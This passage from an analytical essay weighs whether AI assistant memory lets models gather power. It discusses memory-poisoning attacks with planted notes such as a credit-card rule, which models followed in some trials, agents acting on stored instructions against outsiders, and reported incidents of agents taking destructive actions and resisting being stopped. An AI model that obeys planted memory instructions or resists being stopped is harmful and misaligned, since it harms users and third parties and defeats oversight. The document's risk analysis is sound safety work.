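A consumer assistant's memory belongs to the user's account, and the model can't pool notes from different accounts to pursue a plan. Ten bad notes in each of a million accounts are therefore many small, separate problems and don't give a single agent any combined advantage. This seems a strong objection to the idea that memory lets a model gather power. It is a weaker objection to the idea that shared biases add up, which requires only that the same model writes similar notes for many people.

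Much of the memory is also readable text. Anyone can read a note such as "always recommend this card", whereas researchers can't easily inspect what a model learned in training. Readability helped in *Bad Memory*, where Opus identified the planted rule and Haiku deleted it in four of ten trials. Claude's topic files give users the same chance to spot and delete a planted rule.

But users can review only what they can see, and the audit by Jarin and colleagues found that the visible lists are often incomplete. Users can also miss errors in the notes they do see. The illustrator would probably spot an instruction to promote a credit card, but she might not notice that a summary had dropped the word "only".

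Companies replace their models every few months but keep the memories. Replacing a model does break continuity, since any aims it had of its own would not automatically pass to its successor. The new model still receives the old notes, though, and may be more likely than the old one to follow them. GPT-5.5 followed the planted credit card note in all ten single-session trials, while the older GPT-5.2 followed it in four.

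None of these experiments shows a consumer assistant using memory to gather power for itself. In every case, either somebody planted the instruction or the software mishandled a fact. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* lists three main risks that recent work has linked to memory: poisoned records, leaks of private data, and malicious content from ordinary interactions that affects later sessions. It doesn't list assistants accumulating power. So the evidence supports concern about lasting errors and attacks much better than concern that assistants will pursue their own ambitions across sessions.

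Forgetting can be dangerous too. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes real incidents in which software shortened an agent's context and dropped a safety instruction, such as one to confirm before acting. The agents then took destructive actions and resisted attempts to stop them. A 13-week limit on all stored information would eventually delete a user's standing instruction never to send an email without asking. Missing information also causes ordinary mistakes. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 reasoning errors by the best memory agent in their tests, and all 25 involved a failure to retrieve relevant information.

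### When the assistant acts on what it remembers

Several of these objections depend on a person reading the assistant's answer before anything happens. That is less likely when chat shares its memory with an agent such as Cowork, or when an assistant can send messages by itself.

The harm from a stored memory is no longer limited to the account's owner. A note in one person's account can lead an agent to pay the wrong supplier, alter a shared file or, as in the Gemini test by Jarin and colleagues, put private details in an email. In *MemHarmBench*, agents followed stored instructions that targeted outsiders, such as the recipients of a message or a shared document, in 80% of cases with OpenClaw and 64% with Claude Code. Those outsiders can't open the user's settings to see what the agent remembered.

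Readable text also gives less protection, because the agent may act before anyone reads the note. The user sees a finished budget or expense summary, which can look normal. A review would have to happen before the action and show which memory the agent relied on. The illustrator could easily approve "Pay Harbour Supplies £400?" without knowing that the supplier's name came from a stranger's document she had uploaded in March.

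Replacing the model also helps less, because its successor may inherit both the notes and the connected accounts. A stale note about a supplier can do little harm if the new model cannot make payments, but if that access remains open, as it did for the companies whose tokens were stolen, the model can act on the note the same day.

The lack of evidence that assistants gather power still counts against the more dramatic version of the argument, but not against the ordinary version, in which one wrong payee saved in memory leads to the same wrong payment every month. For an agent like that, the number of bad notes matters less than what the agent is allowed to do with them. One bad note could do more harm in an agent with access to a bank account than ten in an assistant that only answers questions.
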